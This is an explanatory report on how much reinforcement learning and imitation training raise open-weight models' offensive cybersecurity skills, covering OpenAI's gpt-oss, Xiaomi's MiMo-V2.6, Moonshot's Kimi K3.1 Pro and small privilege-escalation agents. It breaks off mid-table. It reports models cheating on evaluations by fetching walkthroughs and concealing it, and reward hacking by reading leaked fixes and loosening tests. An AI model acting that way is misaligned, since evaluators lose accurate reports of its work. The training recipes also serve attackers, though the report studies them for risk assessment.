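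In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models often did not admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning, so an evaluator has to inspect what the model did. Wallace and colleagues do not explain how they looked for cheating in the cybersecurity run, and their assurance covers only the browser. The models that CAISI caught had fetched the walkthroughs with command-line tools. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file left in the test environment, which a web filter would not have prevented.

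Blocking too much of the web might explain why the trained model's gain in the final test was so small. The challenge collections that Wallace and colleagues cite are on GitHub, which also hosts a lot of security software and documentation. If their list blocked all of GitHub, the model couldn't use legitimate resources that an attacker's copy could. Undetected cheating can't explain the small gain, because it would have raised the trained model's score.

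Browsing contributed little. According to another model's classification, the trained model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. If the 4% refers to all attempts, browsing helped in about 15% of those in which the model tried it.

### Results on the CTFs and networks

The trained model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional CTFs, but its score was within the original's confidence interval. Both scored below o3. In the model card, OpenAI puts the trained model 3 percentage points behind o3.

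The intervals are somewhat too narrow, which makes it even more plausible that the gain was due to chance. Wallace and colleagues label them 95% intervals but calculate them from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers only 90%. They also resampled the attempts at each challenge but not the challenges themselves, so the intervals don't account for chance in which challenges were included in the set.

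The choice of metric could also have hidden an improvement. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12, which gives full credit for a single success in 12 attempts. If training raised the model's solve rate on a challenge from 25% to 75%, an attacker with one attempt would be three times as likely to succeed, but pass@12 would rise only from 97% to nearly 100%. This kind of improvement seems worth looking for because Shao and colleagues found that RL on mathematics made correct answers more frequent without raising pass@k.

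Every model scored zero on the networks when given only the goal. These scores do not rule out a low success rate, because OpenAI ran only 30 trials of each test, and a model that succeeds 9% of the time would fail all 30 about once in 17 tries. Because the original model also scored zero, the test could not show whether training had brought the model closer to success.

Counting completed steps would have been more sensitive. AISI does this for a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. GLM-5.2 would also have scored zero on a test that records only complete attacks.

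The paper and the model card do not match exactly, partly because OpenAI used a near-final checkpoint (saved version) of gpt-oss for the paper and the release version for the model card. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero on the networks unless they had hints, but according to the model card, no model solved any network even with hints. The different checkpoints could explain this discrepancy if successes with hints were rare, but neither document discusses it.

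The model card calls the cybersecurity results "comparable" to o3's, while the paper stresses that every version of gpt-oss scored lower. Both descriptions are defensible, since the gap is 3 points and the intervals are several points wide. The difference in wording has little effect on OpenAI's conclusion, because a model equal to o3 would still have been well below High.

### Supervised training on a stronger model's successes

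Wallace and colleagues also tried SFT, which did not improve the score. They had an internal precursor of o3 attempt the high-school and uncategorized challenges, then trained gpt-oss to reproduce only the successful attempts.

One possible reason is that the examples contained phrasing and reasoning habits that gpt-oss would not have produced itself. Some of the training then goes into copying another model's style, and it may disrupt habits that worked. RL largely avoids this because the model learns from its own attempts. To reduce the mismatch, the team had gpt-oss reword each message and trained it on the reworded attempts. That did not help either, so style was probably not the main problem. However, the rewording presumably kept the other model's choice of steps, which gpt-oss may not have been able to apply to new challenges.

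The RL and SFT runs differed in more than the training method:

| | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | High-school, collegiate and uncategorized | High-school and uncategorized |
| Who made the attempts | gpt-oss | A precursor of o3, with or without rewording by gpt-oss |
| Result | Slight gain, within the confidence intervals | No improvement |

The SFT run left out the collegiate challenges, which were probably the closest in difficulty to the professional test. Many of the high-school challenges would have taught gpt-oss little, since OpenAI considers them too easy to be worth reporting. Keeping only the successes would also have removed any uncategorized challenges the stronger model could not solve. Wallace and colleagues do not report how many examples or how much compute either run used, so readers can't compare the methods at equal amounts of data or compute.

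These results are too weak to show that RL works better than SFT. RL produced a gain that may be noise, SFT produced none, and RL had more suitable training material. A fair comparison would use the same challenges and computing budget for both methods.

### Retrying and choosing between options

An attacker can also use more compute on each task without changing the weights. METR had asked OpenAI to plot how scores rise with more test-time compute, and OpenAI's outside reviewers also recommended better scaffolding, the software that manages a model's steps and tools. OpenAI tried internal best-of-k sampling, in which the model proposes k possible next commands at every step and picks the one it judges best. This raised scores slightly, but neither it nor SFT added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

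Best-of-k sampling can only help if the model judges its own suggestions well. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss often gave up on promising approaches too soon, so it may have judged them poorly. One reviewer recommended applying the method to all of OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI did not because it expected little further gain.

Starting again from scratch is simpler. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional CTFs at least once. They fitted this curve to its scores:

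pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α allows for attempts that resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, then 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones, because the square root of 100 is 10. The fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts. (A caption in the paper gives the target as 50%, but the main text and the appendix both say 75%.)

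The figure of 367 is a rough guess. If the fit used the 16 attempts per challenge that the model card describes, it extends the curve to more than 20 times the range of the data. In the formula, pass@k also always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, but the model will never reach 75% if more than a quarter of the challenges are beyond its ability.

However, the estimate assumes that the attacker keeps running the same model in the same way. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers will improve their agents, particularly where they can check automatically whether an attempt worked. Using computing equivalent to eight hours on one H100 chip, they raised an agent's performance on InterCode CTF, another set of challenges, by more than 40% relative to its starting level.

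Wei and colleagues also distinguish stateful environments, where the effects of earlier actions persist, from non-stateful ones, where the attacker can start over. The estimate of 367 attempts applies only to non-stateful environments, because a failed attempt on a live system may change the conditions for the next one.

### Why the training added so little

Wallace and colleagues' first explanation is that the cybersecurity run lacked the two main sources of improvement in the biology run. The original gpt-oss never refused a cybersecurity task, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. This explains why there were no easy gains, but not why the model learned so little from practicing on 264 challenges.

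Most of the failures OpenAI saw were not specific to security. The model misunderstood the time limits on its tools, wasted time on slow commands, misread output, made too little use of hints, or gave up and guessed. Since gpt-oss had already had extensive RL on general agent skills before release, OpenAI was not surprised that some extra security training didn't fix these problems.

That may be right, but practice in a particular terminal should teach a model that terminal's time limits. If the model still got them wrong after training, the run may have been too short or may have contained too few useful challenges. General failures are also hard to separate from gaps in security knowledge. A model may abandon a promising approach because it lacks persistence, or because it does not know enough about security to recognize its promise. AISI acknowledges the same difficulty with its own network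 tests, where it cannot tell which kind of weakness makes a model stall.

The training set was small, and the model may have learned from only part of it. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. If it solves a challenge 95% of the time, all 16 attempts succeed in 44% of groups. Wallace and colleagues do not report how many of the 264 challenges were at a useful difficulty.

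OpenAI acknowledges that the set did not cover the full range of skills. It had many cryptography puzzles but no real-world zero-days, which are flaws that a program's developers do not yet know about. Xiaomi has since reported larger gains for MiMo-V2.6 from training on real software vulnerabilities.

Wallace and colleagues also list their simple tools as a limitation. Other researchers have improved results with scaffolding that helps an agent keep track of its progress and hand parts of the task to other agents. Such scaffolding might have compensated for some of the model's poor time management. OpenAI says the CTF scores are probably lower bounds on what the model can do.

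The flat result has many possible causes, so it is not evidence that RL cannot improve a model's hacking ability. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), RL with GRPO raised an agent's pass@8 on unseen cryptography challenges from 35% to 88%. The researchers wrote a program that generates new challenges from 50 families of algorithms, instead of relying on a few hundred old competition puzzles. Their agent also solved enough challenges at the start to give RL successful attempts to reinforce.

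That gain may not carry over to other kinds of hacking, since the researchers trained and tested the agent only on cryptography. But it shows that a flag-based reward can teach a model a great deal when there are enough suitable challenges. OpenAI's run tested the narrower question of how much 264 existing challenges could add to a model that had already had extensive RL.

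## Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and training on real software vulnerabilities

Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, released MiMo-V2.6, a family of open-weight models, in September 2026. It could draw on tens of thousands of documented software bugs to train them, compared with the 264 security challenges OpenAI had. The technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes ordinary product development, not an attempt to estimate what a misuser could do. Security was one of several training subjects, alongside programming, office work and web design.

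The work is still relevant to worst-case estimates, because someone who wanted a hacking model could train one in much the same way. Anyone who downloads MiMo-V2.6 also starts with a model that has already had this training. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that the larger version was the top open-weight model on one widely used index when it came out. Since Xiaomi wanted a good all-round product, a team that cared only about hacking could probably have trained a better hacking model with the same money.

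### A reward for reproducing a known bug

The bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs until they fail. Each bug has a report from a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory and records the error and its location. During training, the model receives the program's source code, a compiled copy it can run, and a description of one bug. It must construct an input that triggers that bug.

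Suppose a calendar program writes past the end of a block of memory when an event's title is too long. The sanitizer's report gives the type of error, a heap buffer overflow, and the function where it happened, say read_title. The model submits a calendar file, and the checker opens it in the program and compares any crash with the report. The model gets a reward of 1 if the file causes a heap buffer overflow in read_title, and 0 if the program crashes in another function, such as draw_month, or opens the file normally.

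The checker has to be this strict because an input can crash a large program in dozens of places. If any crash earned the reward, the model would learn to look for the easiest one. CAISI's check for an unresponsive server had this weakness. Xiaomi's check mostly avoids it. The check is still a simple text comparison, so it takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same crash.

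It can still be wrong, because one bug may surface in different functions depending on the input, and two bugs of the same type may share a function. Xiaomi does not report how often either happens.

The reward also covers only part of what an attacker needs. The description names the type of error and the function, so the model is trained to reproduce bugs that somebody has already found. Xiaomi calls this a foundation for developing exploits, which seems fair, but the reward does not measure whether the model can find an unknown bug or use a crash to take control of a machine.

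### Two checks that gave wrong rewards

CyberGym, a public benchmark for reproducing vulnerabilities, uses a different check. It runs the model's input on the faulty program and on the version that the developers later patched, and accepts the input if only the faulty one crashes. Xiaomi found that this check accepts some incorrect inputs and rejects some correct ones.

In the calendar example, the developers might limit the length of event titles but forget reminder titles. A model that triggers the overflow through a reminder has solved the task, but its file crashes both versions, so the check rejects it. The same update might also happen to repair draw_month. A file that crashes the old draw_month would then pass the check, even though the crash has nothing to do with long titles.

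Such errors distort the score in a benchmark, and in RL they also change what the model learns. If the check wrongly accepts an attempt, training reinforces the steps that led to the wrong bug. If it rejects the only correct attempt in a group, the model learns nothing from having solved the task.

Xiaomi also ruled out using a language model to judge whether an input triggers the right bug. Its verdict on the same input changed between runs, so two attempts that did the same thing could get opposite rewards.

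CyberGym has a related problem because language models wrote its task descriptions. Xiaomi found that these were often too broad and sometimes wrong, and a model that follows a wrong description will fail however capable it is. Xiaomi instead took each description from the sanitizer report that the checker uses, so the description and the check are always consistent.

### Shortcuts and the defences against them

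Even an accurate check can reward a shortcut. Xiaomi's examples come from programming tasks. In one, the model was asked to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a tool for testing Python code. It installed a newer release and read the fix there, so its repair could pass the tests without the model solving the problem itself. On a security task, the equivalent would be looking up a published input that triggers the bug.

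MiMo tended to take such shortcuts in early experiments, so before RL began, Xiaomi trained it on examples written to show the model recognising the mistake and going back to the task. For the programming tasks, Xiaomi also restricted network access and deleted files and later versions of the code that could reveal the answer.

Xiaomi then had another AI agent search the prepared environments for ways to earn the reward without doing the work. The agent found many loopholes that Xiaomi had not seen during training. Xiaomi kept fixing them and rerunning the agent until it could find none that worked in any environment.

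The model being trained might still find something the agent had missed, so Xiaomi kept auditing the model's attempts. On many of the programming tasks, a grading model also compared all the attempts in a group. If it confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked answer, it set that attempt's reward to zero before the advantages were calculated.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass the tests and one of the 4 cheated. Without the correction, the mean reward is 0.25 and the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +0.75, the same as the honest successes. With the correction, the mean falls to 0.1875 and each of the 3 honest successes gets about +0.81. The cheating attempt gets −0.1875, so training discourages the shortcut.

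Confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run for both models. This is a good result for training on this scale, but the figure includes only the hacking that Xiaomi detected. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a rate just under 2% would mean almost 500 hacked attempts per step. The attacking agent had also missed any hacks that remained, which suggests that a clean result from such an agent is not enough by itself.

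Xiaomi does not give a separate figure for security tasks and describes most of its defences in terms of programming. The security rate could be lower, because a crash report leaves little room for interpretation, or higher, because the grading model did not compare attempts at those tasks.

The grading model also discouraged bad work that fell short of cheating. In a trial on programming tasks alone, models trained without it increasingly hid errors and loosened checks to pass the tests, while models trained with it tended to make smaller, more precise changes.

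### Cost and scores of the two large models

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters, and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Only 4% of the tasks were about security. If every task had cost the same, the security tasks would have cost about $104,000 for Pro and $36,000 for Flash. The real amounts could be very different, because the average length of an attempt varied 90-fold across task sources.

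The totals are of the same order of magnitude as the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed for their attacker, but they cover only the RL stage. Xiaomi also used thousands of GPUs and software it had built for the purpose, so an attacker with the same money would still need people who could run such a system.

Xiaomi tested the finished models on four public security benchmarks. The last column gives GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, the highest on all four among the closed models in Xiaomi's comparison.

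| Benchmark | What it tests | V2.6-Pro | V2.6-Flash | V2.5-Pro (previous model) | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing known vulnerabilities | 94.0 | 95.1 | 40.0 | Not given |
| SEC Bench Pro | Reproducing complex vulnerabilities from bug reports | 66.3 | 47.5 | 17.7 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | Progress through the stages of an exploit | 47.9 | 25.3 | 16.6 | 78.5 |
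| ExploitGym | Developing an exploit beyond a crash | 17.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 30.3 |

Both models do best at reproducing bugs, the task most like their training, and much worse at developing exploits. Flash, the smaller model, matches Pro on CyberGym but gets only about a third of Pro's score on ExploitGym. Some of this contrast is a ceiling effect, because CyberGym is too easy to separate the two models. Still, practice at reproducing bugs did not bring Flash's exploitation skills up to Pro's level.

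Xiaomi's CyberGym scores are not comparable with scores on the original benchmark, because Xiaomi repaired the faulty environments using its own method. CyberGym's bugs also come from OSS-Fuzz, and Xiaomi does not describe checking whether any of them were in the training set.

ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, allows a rough comparison with Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test that The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* identifies as ExploitBench. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 16 points higher, though differences in tools or time limits could explain part of the gap. If most of the gap is real, the best open-weight score rose by roughly half in about two months.

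The improvement over V2.5 cannot all be attributed to RL, because Xiaomi also changed the earlier stages of training and, after RL, trained the models further to combine the skills of several specialised versions. For programming, Xiaomi reports scores from before and after RL, which raised Pro from 58.4 to 72.6 on the DeepSWE benchmark. For security, it plots a rise during RL on its own MiMo Cyber Bench but does not give scores for each training stage on the public benchmarks.

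### The 9-billion-parameter experiment

Xiaomi also ran a smaller experiment that shows more clearly what RL added. The company started with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 9 billion parameters, and trained it on MiMo's output in all four subjects using SFT. It then ran RL separately for each subject. The security run used about 1,000 tasks of the kind described above.

The original model scored 5.7 on a small version of MiMo Cyber Bench. SFT raised the score by 25.6 points to 31.3, and RL raised it another 15.7 points to 47.0. Xiaomi does not give the number of test tasks, but the gain from RL is unlikely to be chance unless the test was very small.

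SFT improved Xiaomi's student model, whereas OpenAI's model did not improve after imitating a stronger model's successful attempts. Xiaomi's student started out much weaker, so it had more to learn, and it was trained on far more data. Its SFT data included 11.0 billion tokens of security material, 4.8 billion of which it was trained to reproduce. The examples came from MiMo, so some of the skill the student gained probably originated in RL on that larger model.

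The test tasks came from the same distribution as the RL training tasks, so the 15.7-point gain may overstate how much the model improved at hacking in general. Xiaomi reports no other security test of the 9-billion-parameter model. RL on programming raised the model's score by 8.3 points on Xiaomi's own test, which matched the training tasks, but by only 5.1 and 3.0 points on two public benchmarks. After RL on office work, however, the model gained more on a public test of command-line tasks (15.7 points) than on Xiaomi's own test (8.4 points).

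Xiaomi did not try RL directly on the original Qwen model, which the sparse-reward problem might have made difficult. If the model had a 5.7% chance of solving each task, 39% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success. In practice, it probably solved a few easy tasks fairly often and never solved most of the others. SFT may therefore have supplied the successes that RL needed.

For the same reason, the two gains don't establish which method works better. RL started from a model that had already learned the easier lessons, which made further improvement harder. But the RL run was devoted to security, while security made up only 14% of the SFT data. A fair comparison would also need a version given more SFT instead of RL, which Xiaomi did not train.

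Xiaomi also did not match the costs or report them for this experiment. The cost of the SFT stage would have to include generating billions of tokens of examples with a much larger model. An attacker who can download those examples, or who already has the trained 9-billion-parameter model, avoids that cost.

The scores are averages over three attempts, so they cannot show whether RL taught the model to solve new tasks or only made it more reliable on tasks it already solved occasionally.

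Despite these limits, the experiment is good evidence that RL can greatly improve a small model's security skills. Xiaomi's gain was much larger than OpenAI's, which could be because Xiaomi had more tasks or because its model had more room to improve.

### What the published environments change

Xiaomi published the security tasks, of which there are about 1,000, along with the program that checks them and the RL software. Its *MiMo-V2.6* download page also has the RL-trained versions of Pro and Flash and the 9-billion-parameter model.

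To train on real vulnerabilities, the hypothetical attacker in Wallace and colleagues' study would have had to find suitable bugs, make the programs run reliably, and build a check that did not reward the wrong crash. Xiaomi's downloadable tasks come with this work already done, and there are nearly four times as many of them as OpenAI used.

The release does not provide the hardware or an operator who can keep a large training run working. Its tasks cover only reproducing known bugs, and they may add little to MiMo-V2.6 itself, which was already trained extensively on them. They seem most useful for improving models without that training.

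Skilled attackers could probably have trained models for security work without Xiaomi's tasks. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that a seven-person independent team built its own data and trained open-weight models for this purpose. So the tasks probably give more help to people who have computing power but little security expertise.

A developer preparing a worst-case test could also train on Xiaomi's tasks and report the initial solve rates, which would make a flat result much easier to interpret than OpenAI's. A test that leaves out public training material of this quality now risks underestimating what an attacker could do. Developers who write down their assumptions about the attacker, as Zhang recommends, therefore need to update them whenever a similar release appears.

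### Moonshot's removal of security data

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, removed security material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its October 2026 announcement describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including RL across hundreds of subjects.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at exploiting software as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the mid-training data, used between initial training and the final stages, and to security tasks in the RL mix. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general programming tasks.

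Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the material. In its in-house test, the model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

Removing the security material undid only about a sixth of the improvement. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Kimi K3's score on the same test as 33.3%. The full training had therefore added 57.2 points, and the removal took back 9.5 of them. Most of the remaining gain probably came from getting better at programming and at long tasks generally, though the filter may have missed some security material.

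Allowing three attempts may hide some of the effect, as pass@12 may have done in OpenAI's test. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative.

In *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On the company's own test, the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have scored above DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, but removing hacking skill put it below. This supports the argument that releasing K3.1 Pro adds little risk beyond that of existing open models, as long as nobody can cheaply restore the missing skill.

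Nobody appears to have published a test of whether retraining K3.1 Pro would do so. It probably would, because the released model already solves most of the tasks, which gives an RL run plenty of successes to reinforce, and Xiaomi's environments provide related practice for free. An attacker would also have no reason to stop at 90.5%.

The closest evidence comes from attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which undoing such a filter took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. That is much more than most safeguards added after training can withstand, but Xiaomi used 36 times as many tokens of security material in supervised fine-tuning of its 9-billion-parameter model.

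Even that resistance may not come from the missing data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced it with little effort in an unfiltered model by changing how the model's weights were parameterised. This suggests that a model can be slow to retrain for reasons unrelated to what it has learned, and that filtering may add little protection by itself.

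Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got stronger resistance by actively suppressing medical knowledge during the initial training as well as filtering it out. With both methods, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one as with filtering alone.

Moonshot's removal seems likely to be easier to reverse than any of these, because it came late in training and left intact the programming ability that exploitation depends on. The filtering studies also measured how quickly a model relearns facts from text, whereas an attacker could rebuild K3.1 Pro's missing skill by having it practise on tasks that a program can check.

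## Small open models trained on security exercises

Academic researchers have trained much smaller models on security exercises, some for little more than $100 of computing. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one kind of task with SFT and then RL, and tested it after each stage. Their results therefore show what RL added, which OpenAI's published results do not.

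### One kind of task, learned in two stages

The task is Linux privilege escalation. The model starts with an ordinary user account and has to gain administrator rights by finding a mistake in the machine's configuration. A program confirms success using a random secret stored in a file that only the administrator can read, like a flag in a CTF.

The researchers wrote software that generates practice machines with ten types of mistake and varies details such as usernames and file locations. For the final test, they used 12 scenarios from an existing benchmark and kept those scenarios' details out of the practice machines. Each model attempted every scenario ten times, with up to 60 rounds per attempt. A round is one reply from the model plus the results of any commands in it. The main score counts only successes within the first 20 rounds.

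In the SFT stage, Qwen3 4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, learned to reproduce 2,000 successful attempts at practice machines by a larger open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the RL stage, Qwen3 4B practised on the machines itself.

| Model | Successes within 20 rounds, out of 120 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B as released | 49 | 40.8% |
| After SFT | 95 | 79.2% |
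| After SFT and RL | 112 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 119 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 120 | 100% |

SFT produced the larger gain and RL added to it, as in Xiaomi's experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model. Eleven of the 17 successes that RL added came from two scenarios in which the SFT model had tended to run out of rounds. RL seems to have mainly taught the model to finish within the round limit using techniques it already had.

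The final model succeeded in all 100 attempts at the ten scenarios that resembled its practice machines. It succeeded in only two of ten attempts at a scenario involving a type of mistake that the researchers had deliberately left out of training. In every failed attempt, it noticed the weakness but could not fully exploit it. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, solved that scenario every time, so the small model probably lacked the background knowledge. The 93.3% therefore mostly measures skill at new examples of familiar problems. The test included only one unfamiliar type, which is too few to show how well the training transfers in general.

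The measured gains also depend on the prompt. Normann and colleagues later reran the test with three prompts and twice as many attempts, and RL's gain over SFT ranged from 9 to 15 points. The released model scored 42% with the most detailed prompt and 22% with the shortest, so an evaluator who used the shortest would have measured a 54-point gain from SFT instead of 39.

### What each part of the reward did

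The basic reward was +1 for gaining administrator rights and −1 for failing, with a small deduction if the model sent a reply that the software could not execute. The researchers also tried two bonuses for successful attempts. The first rewarded using fewer of the 20 rounds allowed in training, adding 0.75 for a success in 5 rounds and 0.25 for a success in 15. The second rewarded using less computing time and was worth at most 0.1.

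They trained one model with each combination, starting from the SFT model, and tested it on practice machines it had not seen at ten points during training. The SFT model had solved 76% of these machines within 20 rounds.

| Reward | Within 5 rounds, best version | Within 20 rounds, best version | Within 20 rounds, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
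| With time bonus | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| With both | 63% | 87% | 79% |

The best versions are too close to rank, since each score comes from 100 attempts and has a margin of error of about ±6 points. Rewarding success alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The researchers chose the version with the time bonus as their final model because it did best on their tie-breakers.

The round bonus made the model faster, as intended, but by the end of training it had lowered the 20-round score by 8 points, whether or not the time bonus was also used. Models trained with the round bonus often tried familiar exploits in the first round, before looking for evidence that they would work. This approach works on machines like the ones in training but wastes effort on others.

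A likely reason is that the round bonus keeps changing the model after it has learned the task. Suppose four attempts at a practice machine all succeed, two in 4 rounds and two in 12. With the success-only reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that machine. With the round bonus, the fast attempts get an advantage of +0.2 and the slow ones −0.2, so the model keeps training, but only for speed. The time bonus has the same effect, but much weaker. The experiment can't show whether counting rounds is worse than measuring time, because the round bonus had ten times the weight of the time bonus and the researchers tried only one weight for each. The 8-point drop is only just outside the margin of error when the two pairs of models are pooled.

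Whichever reward was used, scores on unseen machines peaked and then fell, while success on the training machines stayed high. The result of a worst-case test therefore depends heavily on when training stops. An evaluator who used the round bonus and tested only the final version would have seen 75%, compared with 76% before RL, and might have concluded that RL could not improve the model.

### Filtered imitation

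The SFT stage of this study uses filtered imitation, also called rejection sampling fine-tuning. A model attempts each task several times, a checker selects the attempts that succeeded, and SFT trains a model to reproduce them. The checker can be the same program that computes the reward in RL, so a shortcut that passes the check without solving the task will corrupt either kind of training.

Filtered imitation trains only on successful attempts. If a model solves a puzzle in 15 of 16 attempts, filtered imitation discards the failure and trains on 15 examples of something the model can already do. GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of +0.0625 and the failure −0.9375, so the failure counts as much as all the successes together. RL also keeps collecting new attempts as the model improves. In filtered imitation, the attempts often come from a stronger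 model. This helps a student that would almost never succeed by itself, but gives it no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied filtered imitation to CTFs. The researchers turned 658 old competition challenges into working practice environments and had two open-weight models attempt them. The models solved 274. The researchers kept at most two successes per challenge, so that easy ones would not dominate, which left 486 examples. The other 384 challenges contributed no examples because neither model solved them.

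Training on the 486 examples raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-32B from 22.0% to 31.9% (71 to 103 of 323 challenges) across three public sets of CTFs. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters each gained 5.6 points.

To collect more successes, the researchers had shown the teacher models published solutions to some of the challenges, with the flags removed, and then deleted the solutions from the training examples. Normann and colleagues tested a similar idea. Their student had a success rate of 65% on practice machines when trained on examples from a teacher that had seen the solutions, compared with 73% when the teacher had worked unaided. A teacher that knows the answer may take steps the student cannot infer. However, the teacher with the solutions also had its reasoning mode switched off, which could explain the difference equally well.

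In an earlier project, *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the CTF-Dojo team used no practice environments. One copy of a language model played the contestant, while another played the computer and made up the output of each command. The second copy had a published solution and could give hints. The team kept attempts that ended with the correct flag and passed some format and consistency checks, and trained on 9,464 of them.

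This raised Qwen3-32B's score on the same three test sets from 22.0% to 33.4%, a gain of 11.4 points. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the gain as up to 13.1 points in the conference abstract. The result is surprising because the checker is so weak. A correct flag shows that the simulated session reached the right ending, but not that its commands would have worked on a real computer.

Real environments still seem to give more useful examples. CTF-Dojo's student solved only five fewer challenges than Cyber-Zero's after training on about a twentieth as many attempts. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on a tenth of Cyber-Zero's challenges, which would be roughly 950 attempts, lowered its score on the easiest test set from 60.4% to 58.2%. Training the same model on CTF-Dojo's 486 attempts instead raised its score to 71.4%. The two collections also used different challenges, and CTF-Dojo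 had a second teacher, so the real environments may not explain the whole difference.

On the university-level test set, Cyber-Zero's 14-billion-parameter student, trained by imitation, outperformed the untrained model at every number of attempts from one to five. Five attempts are too few to show whether the untrained model would eventually catch up, as Shao and colleagues' results on mathematics suggest it might.

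### Separating the method from the tasks

| | Privilege escalation, SFT | Privilege escalation, RL | CTF-Dojo | Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Filtered imitation | RL after filtered imitation | Filtered imitation | Filtered imitation of simulated attempts |
| Parameters | 4 billion | 4 billion | 32 billion | 32 billion |
| Test | 12 scenarios of one kind | The same | 323 CTFs of six kinds | The same |
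| Rounds counted in the score | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Score | 40.8% to 79.2% | 79.2% to 93.3% | 22.0% to 31.9% | 22.0% to 33.4% |

The main difference between the 93.3% and 31.9% results is in the tasks. Normann and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model practised on the same types of problem that it faced in the test, while the CTFs ranged from high-school exercises to professional competitions. RL did not cause most of the gap, since the model already scored 79.2% after filtered imitation alone. Even before training, it did almost twice as well on its test as a model eight times its size did on the CTFs.

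The number of rounds can also change the ranking. With five rounds, the trained 4-billion-parameter model beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 78% to 67%, but Claude solved everything within 20 rounds. DeepSeek V3.2, with no special training, solved 52.5% within 20 rounds and 92.5% within 60. An attacker with enough time could get most of the benefit of training by running a model without special training for more rounds.

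The rise from 79.2% to 93.3% is the best estimate of what RL contributed, since the model, tasks and limits stayed the same. But the RL stage also added training, and the researchers did not report a version that spent the same amount on more SFT instead. At the rental prices they used, RL cost about $106 and SFT cost $15, excluding the teacher's attempts and the experiments that led to the final design.

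The study also suggests that such training adds little to what attackers already have. The teacher is itself an open-weight model, and even without this training it scored higher than its student. The student is more convenient because it takes up about 8 GB and runs on a home graphics card, while the teacher needs about 160 GB.

An evaluator testing the strongest open-weight model has no better open model to imitate. They could imitate a closed one, as OpenAI did in the SFT run that failed to improve gpt-oss, but a strong student has less to learn from a teacher's successes than Qwen3 4B did. The large gains from imitation in small models are therefore a poor guide to how much a frontier model would gain.

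### Exact answers without an attack

A program can also check security work that involves no hacking. In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) trained models for threat intelligence, in which defenders sort reports about software flaws and attacks into standard categories. In one task, the model reads a public description of a flaw and picks the type of weakness from an official list of more than 900, and the checker compares its answer with the correct entry. Other tasks give partial credit, for example for a severity score close to the official one.

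The researchers compared GRPO with two forms of filtered imitation, using the same 32,000 training questions and the same checkers. One form repeatedly collects correct answers and retrains on them, while the other trains on a fixed collection. They also tested their own method, MinervaRL. The scores are averages over 12 tests.

| Starting model | Before training | Repeated imitation | Fixed-set imitation | GRPO | MinervaRL |
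|---|---|---|---|---|---|
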